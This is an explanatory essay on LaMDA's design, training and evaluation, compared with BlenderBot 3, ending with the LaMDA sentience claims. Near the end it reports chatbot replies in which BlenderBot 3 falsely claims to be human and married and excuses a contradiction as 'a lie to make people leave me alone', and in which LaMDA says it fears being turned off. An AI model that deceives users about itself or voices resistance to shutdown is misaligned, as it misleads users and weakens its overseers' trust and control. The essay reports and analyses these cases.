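The largest version of LaMDA is a decoder-only transformer with 64 layers. It represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has an attention stage, which updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward stage, which processes each list separately.

The attention stage has 128 heads, each working with lists of 128 numbers, so together they use 16,384 numbers per token. Three tables of parameters convert a token's 8,192 numbers into the lists the heads use, and a fourth converts the heads' output back into 8,192 numbers. Each table has 8,192 × 16,384 entries, so the four contain about 0.54 billion parameters.

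The feed-forward stage expands each list to 65,536 numbers and then shrinks it again. A standard transformer does this with two tables, one for each step. LaMDA uses a variant called gated-GELU, which has three:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \big(\mathrm{GELU}(xW_1) \odot xV\big)\,W_2.$$

Here $x$ is the token's list, and $W_1$ and $V$ are tables that each expand it to 65,536 numbers. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two expanded lists entry by entry, so each number in the first scales the matching number in the second. $W_2$ shrinks the result back to 8,192 numbers. The three tables contain 3 × 8,192 × 65,536 parameters, or about 1.61 billion.

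Over 64 layers, this gives

$$64 \times (4 \times 8{,}192 \times 16{,}384 + 3 \times 8{,}192 \times 65{,}536) \approx 1.374 \times 10^{11},$$

or 137.4 billion, which matches the 137B that Thoppilan and colleagues report. Their figure leaves out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that table would add only about 0.26 billion.

LaMDA has fewer layers than OPT-175B (64 against 96) and represents each token with a shorter list of numbers (8,192 against 12,288). But each LaMDA layer has more parameters (2.15 billion against 1.81 billion) because its feed-forward stage is wider.

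Google also trained two smaller versions to measure the effect of size. The 2B version has 10 layers, a width of 2,560 and 40 heads, and the 8B version has 16 layers, a width of 4,096 and 64 heads. If both have the same proportions as the large model, the formula gives 2.1 billion and 8.6 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of skills that appear only in larger models, lists the same sizes.

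### The pre-training text

Google trained Meena on conversations alone, but added ordinary web text to LaMDA's pre-training data, which made the pre-trained model, LaMDA-PT, usable for tasks other than dialogue. The dataset contains 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues, with an average of about 12 utterances per dialogue. Over 90% of it is in English. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" gives its composition as follows.

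| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Dialogues from public forums | 50% |
| C4, a cleaned collection of web pages | 12.5% |
| Pages from programming sites, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages | 12.5% |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% |
| Other web pages in English | 6.25% |
| Web pages in other languages | 6.25% |

These shares can't describe the raw text. Wikipedia's share, an eighth of 1.56 trillion words, would be 195 billion words, but English Wikipedia has only a few billion. The share for programming sites also looks too high. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), another Google paper, describes an unnamed 137B model that is almost certainly LaMDA-PT, because its training data had the same number of documents and tokens as LaMDA's. According to *Google LaMDA LLM*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, Google's researchers were not allowed to name LaMDA in their early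 papers. Web pages containing both code and text made up 18.7 billion tokens of the unnamed model's training data, or 0.7%.

The percentages are therefore probably sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each source. With such weights, training repeats a small source like Wikipedia many times but may never use most of a large one.

### How much of the text the model saw

The 2.81 trillion tokens are the size of the dataset, and LaMDA saw far fewer during training. How many is unclear, because the published figures disagree. (Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, even give a different size for the dataset, 2.49 trillion tokens.)

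Thoppilan and colleagues report about 3 million training steps with 256,000 tokens each, which makes 768 billion tokens. They also report a total of $3.55 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is enough for only about 430 billion tokens at six operations per parameter per token, the rule of thumb applied to OPT above. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion tokens, and a table in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) lists 168 billion. Neither paper explains where its figure comes from.

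| Basis | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by Hoffmann and colleagues | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Estimate from the reported operations | 430 billion | 3.1 |
| Listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | 674 billion | 4.9 |
| Estimate from steps and tokens per step | 768 billion | 5.6 |

The training hardware limits how many tokens the model could have processed. Google trained it for 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, its own neural network processors. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper on the next generation of these chips, gives the top speed of a TPU v3 as 123 trillion operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, the chips could have performed $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about what 768 billion tokens require. They averaged only 56.5% of top speed, so 768 billion must be too high unless training took longer than reported.

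However, the figure of 3 million steps is evidently rounded, and 2.6 million steps would give about 674 billion tokens. For the two smaller models, multiplying steps by tokens per step gives 128 and 133 billion, close to the 137 and 132 billion in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. This is some reason to trust the 674 billion figure too, though training on that many tokens would still have required the chips to run at 88% of their top speed. The figure of 168 billion looks too low, since it would account for only two fifths of the reported operations. A reasonable estimate is that LaMDA was trained on between 430 and 700 billion tokens, or 15% to 25% of the size of its dataset.

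Even the higher figures are low by later standards. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and concluded that a model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a 280B model trained with the same amount of computation on far less text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the resulting rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a 137B model needs 2.7 trillion tokens, nearly all of LaMDA's dataset. Google could instead have used the computation it reports to train a model of about 54B parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.

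OPT-175B was scheduled to train on 300 billion tokens, only 1.7 per parameter. Both systems were therefore weaker than their size suggests, and their failures are poor evidence of what a model with well over 100 billion parameters can learn.

Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that pre-training the largest model used 451 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused 25 tons of carbon emissions, a third of the figure for OPT-175B. They attribute the low emissions mainly to the sources of Google's electricity.

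### One model that writes and rates

LaMDA-PT can hold a conversation without fine-tuning. It writes 16 candidate replies independently, drawing each token at random from the 40 most probable. It then picks the candidate with the best score, based on the reply's probability and length. This method, which Google had used for Meena, favours replies that people are likely to write, including many dull or unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning gave LaMDA a better way to choose among candidates.

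Google collected examples by having crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about any topic. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the context and interesting. Five people rated each reply, and it counted as having a quality if at least three of them said yes. A reply that was not sensible also counted as neither specific nor interesting.

Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of this collection as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The first figure is almost twice the second, so it may include both speakers' turns, while the second includes only LaMDA's replies. The required length of 14 to 30 turns per conversation supports this, because 121,000 turns average about 19 per conversation and 61,000 average fewer than 10.

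To make LaMDA safer, Google collected another 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. Some were ordinary chats, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others, people tried to provoke harmful replies. Raters judged about 86% of the replies safe. The raters' rules forbid LaMDA to spread or reinforce misinformation that creates a risk of harm. This gave LaMDA some training in not agreeing with false statements, but only dangerous ones, so a reply that accepts a story about a fish eating a cat doesn't break the rules.

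The developers then turned the ratings into text. Each rating example consists of the conversation, a marker, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The model learns to predict only the final digit. In other examples it learns to predict the reply, so one network can both generate replies and score them as a discriminator. Using one network also saves computation, because LaMDA has already processed the conversation and the reply by the time it finishes writing. It needs to process only a few more tokens to find the probability that the next digit is a 1.

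In a conversation, LaMDA first removes every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight because this worked well for all their measures.

Suppose a user writes that her pet fish ate the cat, and LaMDA produces four candidate replies. The replies and numbers in this example are invented. One candidate, that the cat deserved it, falls below the safety threshold. The other three get the following ratings.

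| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| "Wait, a fish ate your cat?" | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 3.90 |
| "I love cats. What colour is yours?" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

LaMDA would send the second reply, which scores so much higher on specificity and interest that it would win even if its probability of being sensible were only 0.57. The ranking can therefore favour a reply that questions the user, though nobody designed it for that purpose. But LaMDA can only send one of the candidates it has generated, so if all of them accept the story, its reply will too.

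The probabilities may also be unreliable for such a message, because the crowdworkers' conversations probably gave the discriminator few impossible claims to learn from.

Thoppilan and colleagues also ran the discriminators over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data and kept the 800,000 that scored well enough on safety and quality. They then fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like these, which improved the candidates as well as the choice among them. Human ratings thus determined which existing messages LaMDA learned to imitate, although all the human annotations together amount to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

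If the filtering removed conversations because someone had said something absurd, it also removed examples of other people reacting with surprise. Thoppilan and colleagues do not describe the discarded turns, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, about 0.2% of the chip time used for pre-training. As with BlenderBot 3, nearly all of the model's knowledge of the world must come from pre-training.

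### Checking a draft against outside sources

A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting but still false. To reduce false statements, Google gave LaMDA a toolset consisting of a search system, a calculator and a translator. LaMDA sends a line of text to the toolset, and all three tools try to process it. Given "135+7721", the calculator returns 7856. Given "How old is Rafael Nadal?", the calculator returns nothing, but the search system returns his age (35 at the time). The search system can also return short passages from web pages, along with the pages' addresses.

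LaMDA learned to use the toolset by imitating crowdworkers. In 4,000 conversations, totaling 40,000 turns, the workers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. In another 1,000 conversations, totaling 9,000 turns, they marked LaMDA's own queries and corrections as correct or incorrect.

From these examples, LaMDA learned two further tasks. In the first, it reads the conversation and its own draft reply, and writes a query. In the second, it also reads the query and the result, and writes either a corrected reply or another query. The first word of its output determines whether the text goes to the toolset or to the user. LaMDA repeats the second task until it replies to the user or reaches a limit that the developers set. For example, if the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, LaMDA changes the number and sends the reply.

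Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the loop with a conversation about Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian sculptor. One of them asked LaMDA what it thought of her sculptures. The draft reply praised her work and added the plausible-sounding claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

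LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne". The first result, from an Australian gallery's website, said that Gascoigne had taken up art late in life. LaMDA then repeated the query, which brings up the next result. That result said she had practised avant-garde ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. LaMDA could make up to four queries in this conversation but stopped after two. Its final reply left out Miró, called Gascoigne's life inspiring and mentioned the flower arranging, with a link to the source.

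Thoppilan and colleagues say the change happened because nothing in the search results supported the claim. No step in the loop compares the two artists' dates, as a person might do to conclude that the story was very unlikely. LaMDA made the correction because it had learned to replace claims it could not support.

The loop is less reliable when a question requires reasoning before the lookup. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The user then asked how many apples would remain if he had 184,624 and gave 18,371 to Ben. The answer is 166,253, but LaMDA replied 164,292. When the user reworded the question slightly, LaMDA replied that he had 6 apples left and linked to a homework website. A calculator could have done the subtraction, but LaMDA first had to turn the word problem into a calculation.

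LaMDA's training in checking facts deliberately skipped common sense. Crowdworkers first asked whether a reply contained any claim that might need a source. If it did, they asked whether the claim was about something other than the character LaMDA was playing, and then whether it went beyond simple matters of common sense. If the answer to any of these questions was no, they marked the reply as good. This was a sensible way to save effort, since nobody needs a source for the fact that horses have four legs. The procedure also had no step for a claim that conflicts with common sense, though a crowdworker who saw one might well have corrected it anyway.

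### Setting a role

Developers can give LaMDA a role without further training by writing the start of the conversation. To make it play Mount Everest for teaching purposes, Thoppilan and colleagues began every conversation with the message "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" LaMDA then answered questions in the first person, explaining for example how old Edmund Hillary was when he reached "the top of me". A second version, which recommended music, needed several opening messages, which also showed it how short its answers should be. The developers also adjusted the ranking to favour replies with YouTube links.

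After such a greeting, the most likely continuation is more text in Everest's voice. LaMDA-PT stayed in character almost as well as the finished system, so the ability comes mostly from pre-training. LaMDA sometimes referred to Everest in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that the greeting was too weak to outweigh the training data, in which the speakers talk as people.

LaMDA can correct a user while playing a role. In another published conversation, it played a Weddell seal, and when the user asked how it cooked its fish, it replied that seals eat their fish raw. This reply applies common sense within an absurd situation, and a similar one would have suited the driver in the bakery example.

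However, role-setting makes the model's response to an absurd statement harder to interpret. Mountains can't talk, but LaMDA is useful in the role of a mountain only if it responds as though they could. When a user writes that her fish ate the cat, that message also becomes part of the text that LaMDA continues. LaMDA may respond as if it were the start of a story, and nothing in the input shows whether the user is inventing a story or reporting an event.

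### Retrieving first or checking afterwards

BlenderBot 3 looks for information before it writes a reply, while LaMDA writes a draft and then looks for information about it. The table compares LaMDA with the 175B version of BlenderBot 3.

| | BlenderBot 3 | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| When it searches | Before writing the reply | After writing a draft |
| Basis for deciding to search | The user's latest message | The conversation and the draft |
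| Replies written for each message | One | Several (16 for LaMDA-PT) |
| Who rates the replies | A separate classifier, for safety only | The same model, for safety and quality |
| Long-term memory | A list of stored sentences | None described |

BlenderBot 3 searches first, so it can build its reply around what it finds, but a poor search result can also make the reply worse. LaMDA first drafts a reply from what it learned in training, then searches mostly to correct the draft. Thoppilan and colleagues preferred this order because they could add fact-checking without losing the improvements in quality and safety from the earlier fine-tuning. Searching after drafting might have helped with the demolished roller coaster at Coney Island, since LaMDA could have looked up the ride after suggesting it, though it would still have had to pick out the demolition date from the results.

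The order of LaMDA's steps is not entirely clear. In their introduction, Thoppilan and colleagues place the final ranking after the search, but the Gascoigne example begins with a single draft. If LaMDA searches separately for each of several candidates, it could need many more model runs per reply than BlenderBot 3 does.

Writing several candidates matters more for common sense than the order of search. Suppose that a model questions an absurd statement in 5% of the replies it writes. A system that writes one reply will question the statement 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 independent candidates questions it is

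$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56.$$

LaMDA would then have a suitable reply to rank first more than half the time. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that two models with the same common sense could behave quite differently because of how their programs select replies. Outside researchers could not easily test this on LaMDA because Google released neither the model nor its data, as Shuster and colleagues point out.

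Like BlenderBot 3, LaMDA has no step that checks whether the user's statement is plausible. It checks the claims in its own draft, so it examines a user's claim only if the draft repeats or answers it. In one published conversation, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA replied that there was no evidence he ever had, and gave a link. Because the question was about a historical event, any answer had to contain a claim that LaMDA could look up. A few messages later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA replied that he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

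In another conversation, LaMDA gave a recipe for key lime pie, and the user asked how many giraffes it required. LaMDA replied that the user was the chef and would know best. This may have been a joke, or LaMDA may have treated giraffes as an ordinary ingredient. The reply made no factual claim, so the toolset had nothing to check.

LaMDA already had most of what it would need to check the user's statements too. Thoppilan and colleagues used its discriminators to rate messages that people had written when they filtered the 2.5 million turns of dialogue. The same discriminators could estimate how sensible the user's latest message is, and a low estimate could raise the rank of candidate replies that ask for clarification. Thoppilan and colleagues do not report trying this.

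## How well did the two systems converse in tests and in public use?

Meta and Google both asked people to judge their systems' replies, but they ran their tests differently. Meta had crowdworkers chat with BlenderBot 3 and rate each reply as it came. In most of its tests, Google gave LaMDA the start of an existing conversation, had it write the next reply, and showed the result to raters who had not taken part in the conversation. Because of this difference, we can't use the scores to decide which system was better, but we can use them to compare each system with older or simpler models.

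### BlenderBot 3 in short chats

For the main test, Shuster and colleagues collected 100 conversations with each of five models. In each conversation, a crowdworker played a role from an existing collection of chats on many topics. The crowdworker wrote seven messages and the model wrote eight. After each reply from the model, the crowdworker marked yes or no for whether it was consistent, knowledgeable, factually correct and engaging, and at the end gave an overall rating out of 5. The test produced about 800 judged replies per model.

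| Model | Consistent | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 87.0% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% | 4.32 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 83.0% | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 4.11 |
| SeeKeR | 77.5% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 84.0% | 4.34 |
| BB3-3B | 80.6% | 46.3% | 3.3% | 89.0% | 4.27 |
| BB3-175B | 85.8% | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 4.45 |

BB3-175B has the highest overall rating, but its lead is statistically significant only over BlenderBot 2. The clearest improvement is in knowledge. Crowdworkers called BB3-175B knowledgeable about three times as often as the first BlenderBot. The first BlenderBot had no search engine, and Shuster and colleagues note that it tended to make engaging remarks without mentioning facts. Crowdworkers still found it the most engaging of the five systems.

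Consistency is the measure closest to common sense, and BB3-175B did no better on it than the first BlenderBot, released in 2020. The gap of 1.2 points is about ten replies out of 800, so the two are best treated as equal. At 85.8%, BB3-175B gave slightly more than one inconsistent reply per chat. The first BlenderBot may have been less likely to contradict itself because it made fewer claims.

The two sizes of BlenderBot 3 were equally knowledgeable, but the larger one was more consistent (85.8% against 80.6%). This makes sense if the facts come mostly from the search engine, which both use, while keeping a conversation coherent depends on the network. But the smaller model, BB3-3B, also has a different design, so size may not be the whole explanation.

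In its launch announcement, Meta AI (2022) said that BlenderBot 3 was twice as knowledgeable as BlenderBot 2 and factually incorrect 47% less often. The first claim fits the table, but the rate of factually incorrect replies there falls from 3.1% to 2.1%, a drop of 32%. That drop amounts to about eight replies and is not statistically significant.

### Tasks and current events

Crowdworkers also asked the models for help with tasks from the FITS collection, such as finding a healthy recipe. BB3-175B gave a good reply 64.8% of the time. OPT-175B, the model it was fine-tuned from, did so 43.0% of the time with a few worked examples in its input and 31.0% with instructions alone. Fine-tuning seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison somewhat favours BlenderBot 3, because it had trained on conversations of this kind and Shuster and colleagues did not try to find the best instructions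 for OPT.

The first BlenderBot gave a good reply to only 24.8% of messages in this test, and its overall rating was 2.63, compared with 4.32 in the short chats. So the same model can seem excellent or poor depending on what people want from it. Even BB3-175B failed in over a third of its replies. The crowdworkers most often blamed its use of the search results (11.6% of replies), followed by the wording of the reply (8.2%) and the search query (7.5%).

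A third test compared BB3-175B with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Shuster and colleagues took 300 names from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022 and asked both models for the latest news about each. Judges chose between the two replies on five qualities.

| Quality | BB3-175B preferred | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|---|
| More up to date | 82% | 18% |
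| More specific | 76% | 24% |
| More truthful | 51% | 49% |
| More interesting | 50% | 50% |
| More sensible | 43% | 57% |

The first result is unsurprising because BlenderBot 3 could search the web, and the researchers added "news july 2022" to its queries, while InstructGPT had only its training data. InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing about the topic lately. BlenderBot 3 often copied text from its search results, including text that was old, wrong or oddly formatted.

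The result for sensibleness is harder to interpret. Crowdworkers had to say which speaker "responds sensibly" and which "doesn't quite make sense", and they could not call a tie. InstructGPT may have won because it understood the questions better, or because a reply like "I haven't heard anything" is sensible after almost any question about the news. Shuster and colleagues similarly note that a model that always avoided answering would count as truthful 100% of the time.

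### LaMDA, its size and its fine-tuning

Google measured LaMDA's quality on 1,477 conversations of at most three turns, which it had earlier used to test Meena. Crowdworkers rated the replies under the three-out-of-five rule used for the fine-tuning data. To test safety, Google had the model reply to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke it.

A separate test, with 784 turns, measured groundedness, which is the share with support from a known source among replies that make claims about the outside world. All figures in the table are percentages. LaMDA-PT is the model after pre-training only.

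| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT, 2B | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| LaMDA-PT, 8B | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| LaMDA-PT, 137B | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| LaMDA, 2B | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| LaMDA, 8B | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
| LaMDA, 137B | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Without fine-tuning, making the model nearly seventy times larger raised sensibleness by only 3.6 points. Fine-tuning raised it by 12.1 points at the largest size, and the fine-tuned 2B model scored slightly above the 137B model without fine-tuning. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that pre-training alone would need a model several orders of magnitude larger to reach 92.3%. By a rough calculation, the model would have to be a million times larger, because the pre-trained models gained about 2 points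 for each tenfold increase in size and the largest was about 12 points short. This trend rests on only three data points, but it suggests that increasing size alone was a very inefficient way to get more sensible replies.

Model size made more difference after fine-tuning. Sensibleness rose by 10.5 points between the 2B and 137B versions of LaMDA. A larger model may generate better candidate replies and also rate them more accurately.

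However, the fine-tuning directly targeted these scores by teaching LaMDA to pick the replies that raters would call sensible. People preferred the results, so LaMDA did become better at what the raters rewarded, but we can't assume it improved equally in any part of common sense that the ratings missed.

The figure for groundedness also needs some unpacking. Google reports a related measure, informativeness, which is the share of all replies that make supported claims about the world. It was 62.3% for LaMDA and 41.3% for LaMDA-PT. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any such claim:

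$$\frac{62.3}{73.2} \approx 85\%, \qquad \frac{41.3}{57.9} \approx 71\%.$$

LaMDA made claims more often than LaMDA-PT did. About 23% of all LaMDA's replies contained a claim that raters could not support, compared with 30% for LaMDA-PT. This is a smaller improvement than the groundedness scores suggest.

Only part of the gain in groundedness came from searching. Fine-tuning for quality and safety had already raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%, and training with the search system and the other tools added the last 5.3 points. That last stage did not improve sensibleness, which went from 92.8% to 92.3%.

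### The human baseline

Google also had crowdworkers write replies to a sample of the same conversations, and had those replies rated the same way. LaMDA scored close to the workers on several measures and higher on interestingness. This is weaker evidence of LaMDA's ability than it may seem, because the workers were told to be sensible, specific and interesting but had little training and no extra pay for doing it well. Thoppilan and colleagues call the workers' replies a possibly weak baseline, and note that it is hard to write very interesting replies for little pay.

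A person replying to two or three lines of a stranger's conversation also lacks most of what makes human conversation good, such as a shared history and a reason to care about the answer. A system that matches that person can still be much worse at conversation than a friend or an attentive colleague.

On safety and groundedness, LaMDA remained well behind the crowdworkers, who could use search tools. Without those tools, the crowdworkers were less informative than LaMDA, which suggests that the results on informativeness depend heavily on access to search.

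The raters were another weak point. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they made only limited checks of the ratings against experts' judgements and did not study how the raters disagreed. A reply that three of the five raters found sensible counts the same as one that all five did. The split votes might have been the most useful part of the data for studying common sense.

### Mount Everest and the music adviser

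Google tested LaMDA and LaMDA-PT in two roles, Mount Everest and a music adviser. Crowdworkers held conversations totaling 600 turns with the models, and other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was helpful and suited the role. To count as helpful, a reply had to contain correct information, which the crowdworkers checked with a search system.

| Model and role | Helpful | In character |
|---|---|---|
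| LaMDA as Mount Everest | 65% | 91% |
| LaMDA-PT as Mount Everest | 18% | 85% |
| LaMDA as music adviser | 57% | 89% |
| LaMDA-PT as music adviser | 31% | 84% |

LaMDA's advantage was mainly in helpfulness. When asked its height in the role of Mount Everest, LaMDA-PT replied that it would not give its "vitals" and that the user was probably not worthy of the information. The reply was funny and in character, but it didn't answer the question. LaMDA replied that it was over 29,000 feet tall.

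Even so, when LaMDA played Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the crowdworkers could not trace to a known source. As a music adviser, it failed to recommend any music in about 9% of its replies and gave a broken link in about 7%.

### What the ratings capture of common sense

Google's instructions for rating sensibleness begin "Use your common sense here." Raters judge whether a reply is completely reasonable in context. If anything seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, or if they are in doubt, they must mark the reply as not making sense. Under such a strict rule, 92.3% is a strong score for a system of early 2022.

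But the score measures only how often LaMDA wrote something that a rater with common sense would accept, which is easier than having common sense. GenericBot, the program that can only say "I don't know" and "ok", scored 70%, which makes LaMDA-PT's 80.2% look much less impressive.

The short contexts also made the test easier. With at most three turns to go on, a model has few earlier statements to contradict, and the raters never saw whether it would remember them ten messages later. Small error rates add up, too. If 7.7% of replies fail to make sense, and each reply fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in ten replies is

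$$1 - 0.923^{10} \approx 55\%.$$

In practice, errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the figure. A user who talked to LaMDA for 15 minutes could still expect to get some nonsense fairly often.

Neither company tested whether its system would object to absurd statements. The people in Meta's short chats played their roles, those in the task test wanted help, and Google's provocative messages were meant to draw harmful replies. A model that never questioned anything a user said could have scored well in all of these tests.

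The conversations that Google published are more revealing in some ways, but because the researchers selected them, they show only what can go wrong. Two of LaMDA's worst replies are about the six remaining apples and Yuri Gagarin's moon rocks. It is clear without arithmetic that someone who gives away 18,371 of 184,624 apples has more than six left. A few messages before the reply about moon rocks, LaMDA had told the user that Gagarin did not land on the moon, but it failed to apply that fact.

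In another conversation, a user asked what to do if he was in a tree during a storm. LaMDA advised him to keep a safe distance from the tree, and then to find a safe place to climb down. The second piece of advice is reasonable, but the first is the usual warning about trees and lightning, which doesn't help someone already in the tree. When a user asked how long pickles take to ferment, LaMDA said that it fermented its own for "a few days to a few hours". The range is in reverse order, and LaMDA, as a language model, cannot ferment pickles.

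Thoppilan and colleagues also present a conversation as evidence that LaMDA has some common-sense knowledge. LaMDA correctly answered that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because the trophy was too big, and that town councillors had refused demonstrators a permit because the councillors feared violence. Both are well-known Winograd examples published years before LaMDA was trained, so its training data may have included them and their answers.

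In a less familiar puzzle, Anthony leaves a book on a table, and Sonya moves it to a drawer while he is away. LaMDA said that Anthony would look in the drawer first. The user corrected it and then asked the same kind of question about Sally, whose marble Anne has moved from a basket to a box. This time LaMDA answered correctly. The correction may have helped, but the Sally and Anne story is also a standard psychology test, so this success is hard to interpret.

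BlenderBot 3 made similar mistakes. In one conversation that Shuster and colleagues published, it wrote that it had taste buds. In another, it wrote that it was surprised to learn it was a bot.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Visitors could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside any reply, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of reasons. The following figures come from 15,088 messages by BB3-3B and 9,197 by BB3-175B. Meta collected the two sets at different times, so small differences between the models may mean nothing.

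| Feedback | BB3-3B | BB3-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 3.41% | 4.00% |
| Off topic or ignoring the user | 1.49% | 1.15% |
| Nonsensical or incorrect | 1.25% | 1.10% |
| Rude or inappropriate | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Spam or advertising | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Other reason for dislike | 0.35% | 0.46% |

For BB3-175B, 1.10% is about 100 messages. Meta AI misreported the percentage, which is a share of messages, as the share of users who had flagged a reply. In a note of 8 August, with 260,000 messages collected, the company put the share flagged as nonsensical at 1.36%. It added that only a quarter of participants had given feedback.

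The other 98.9% of messages did not necessarily make sense, since users left no feedback of any kind on 93% of BB3-175B's messages. Some users presumably didn't bother to give feedback, and others wouldn't have recognised a plausible falsehood.

Even a user's thumbs-up is unreliable. Shuster and colleagues showed some of the messages that users had rated to three crowdworkers each. In 30% of the cases where the user had liked the message, at least one crowdworker disliked it.

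The crowdworkers also rated the messages that the public wrote to the chatbot, and classed 31% of them as bad. Rudeness was the most common reason, but 21% of the bad messages, or about 6.5% of all those rated, were nonsensical or incorrect. The website had collected many of these nonsensical or incorrect messages, along with the chatbot's replies. Shuster and colleagues do not report how BlenderBot 3 handled them, though doing so would have come closer to testing common sense than anything they measured.

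### What reporters found

Journalists started testing BlenderBot 3 within days, and many of its replies were false or offensive. Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that it repeated stereotypes about Jews and gave conflicting views of Donald Trump. It also called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the world's greatest president. According to The National (2022), it told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Trump was still the US president and "always will be", although Joe Biden was president at the time.

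Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of such systems, suggested to CNN that the error about Trump came from training text written while Trump was in office. This is plausible but can't fully explain the error, because BlenderBot 3 could search the web. Either it didn't search, or its reply didn't use the results. Old training text also wouldn't make it reasonable to say that anyone will always be president.

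BlenderBot 3's opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, varied between conversations. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, collected verdicts ranging from "great and a very smart man" to "a bad person". These would not count as contradictions in Meta's consistency test, because each crowdworker judged a single chat. The program draws words at random and has no settled opinions to report, so we should expect this inconsistency, even though it would seem dishonest in a person.

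Contradictions within a single conversation are more serious. Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, describes chats in which BlenderBot 3 said that it was alive and human, watched anime and had a wife. When CNN's reporters caught it contradicting itself, it replied, "That was just a lie to make people leave me alone." Its training partly explains this. Many of the conversations it learned from came from crowdworkers playing assigned characters, so it learned to invent details like a wife and a hobby. Its excuse sounds like that of a person caught in a lie, and it shows that a chatbot can respond fluently to a charge of inconsistency without becoming more consistent.

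These reports show that BlenderBot 3 could fail in such ways, but not how often it did, because the reporters were looking for odd replies and published the most striking ones. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by then. Meyer thought her defence was fair, but worried that a demonstration limited to Americans would produce a chatbot with an American view of the world.

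### The claim that LaMDA was sentient

BlenderBot 3 also told CNN that it was sentient, but the claim drew little attention. Similar statements by LaMDA had become international news two months earlier. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing LaMDA-based chatbots for hate speech and other harmful output. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he became convinced that the model was a self-aware person and submitted transcripts of nine conversations as evidence. In one, the chatbot said it believed it was a person and feared being turned off.

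Google put Lemoine on leave in early June 2022 for breaching confidentiality. Accounts of the breach differ. InDaily Queensland's *I'm not a robot* (2022) mentions that he went public without consulting his superiors, while *LaMDA Comes Alive?* says that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA and spoken to a member of Congress. Google dismissed him in July.

In remarks quoted by 9to5Google, Lemoine gave three reasons for his belief: that LaMDA used language more creatively than any earlier system, that it had feelings and subjective experiences, and that it wanted people to know about its rich inner life. Outsiders could observe how LaMDA used language, but a system might use language well without feeling anything. The second and third reasons rest largely on what LaMDA said about itself.

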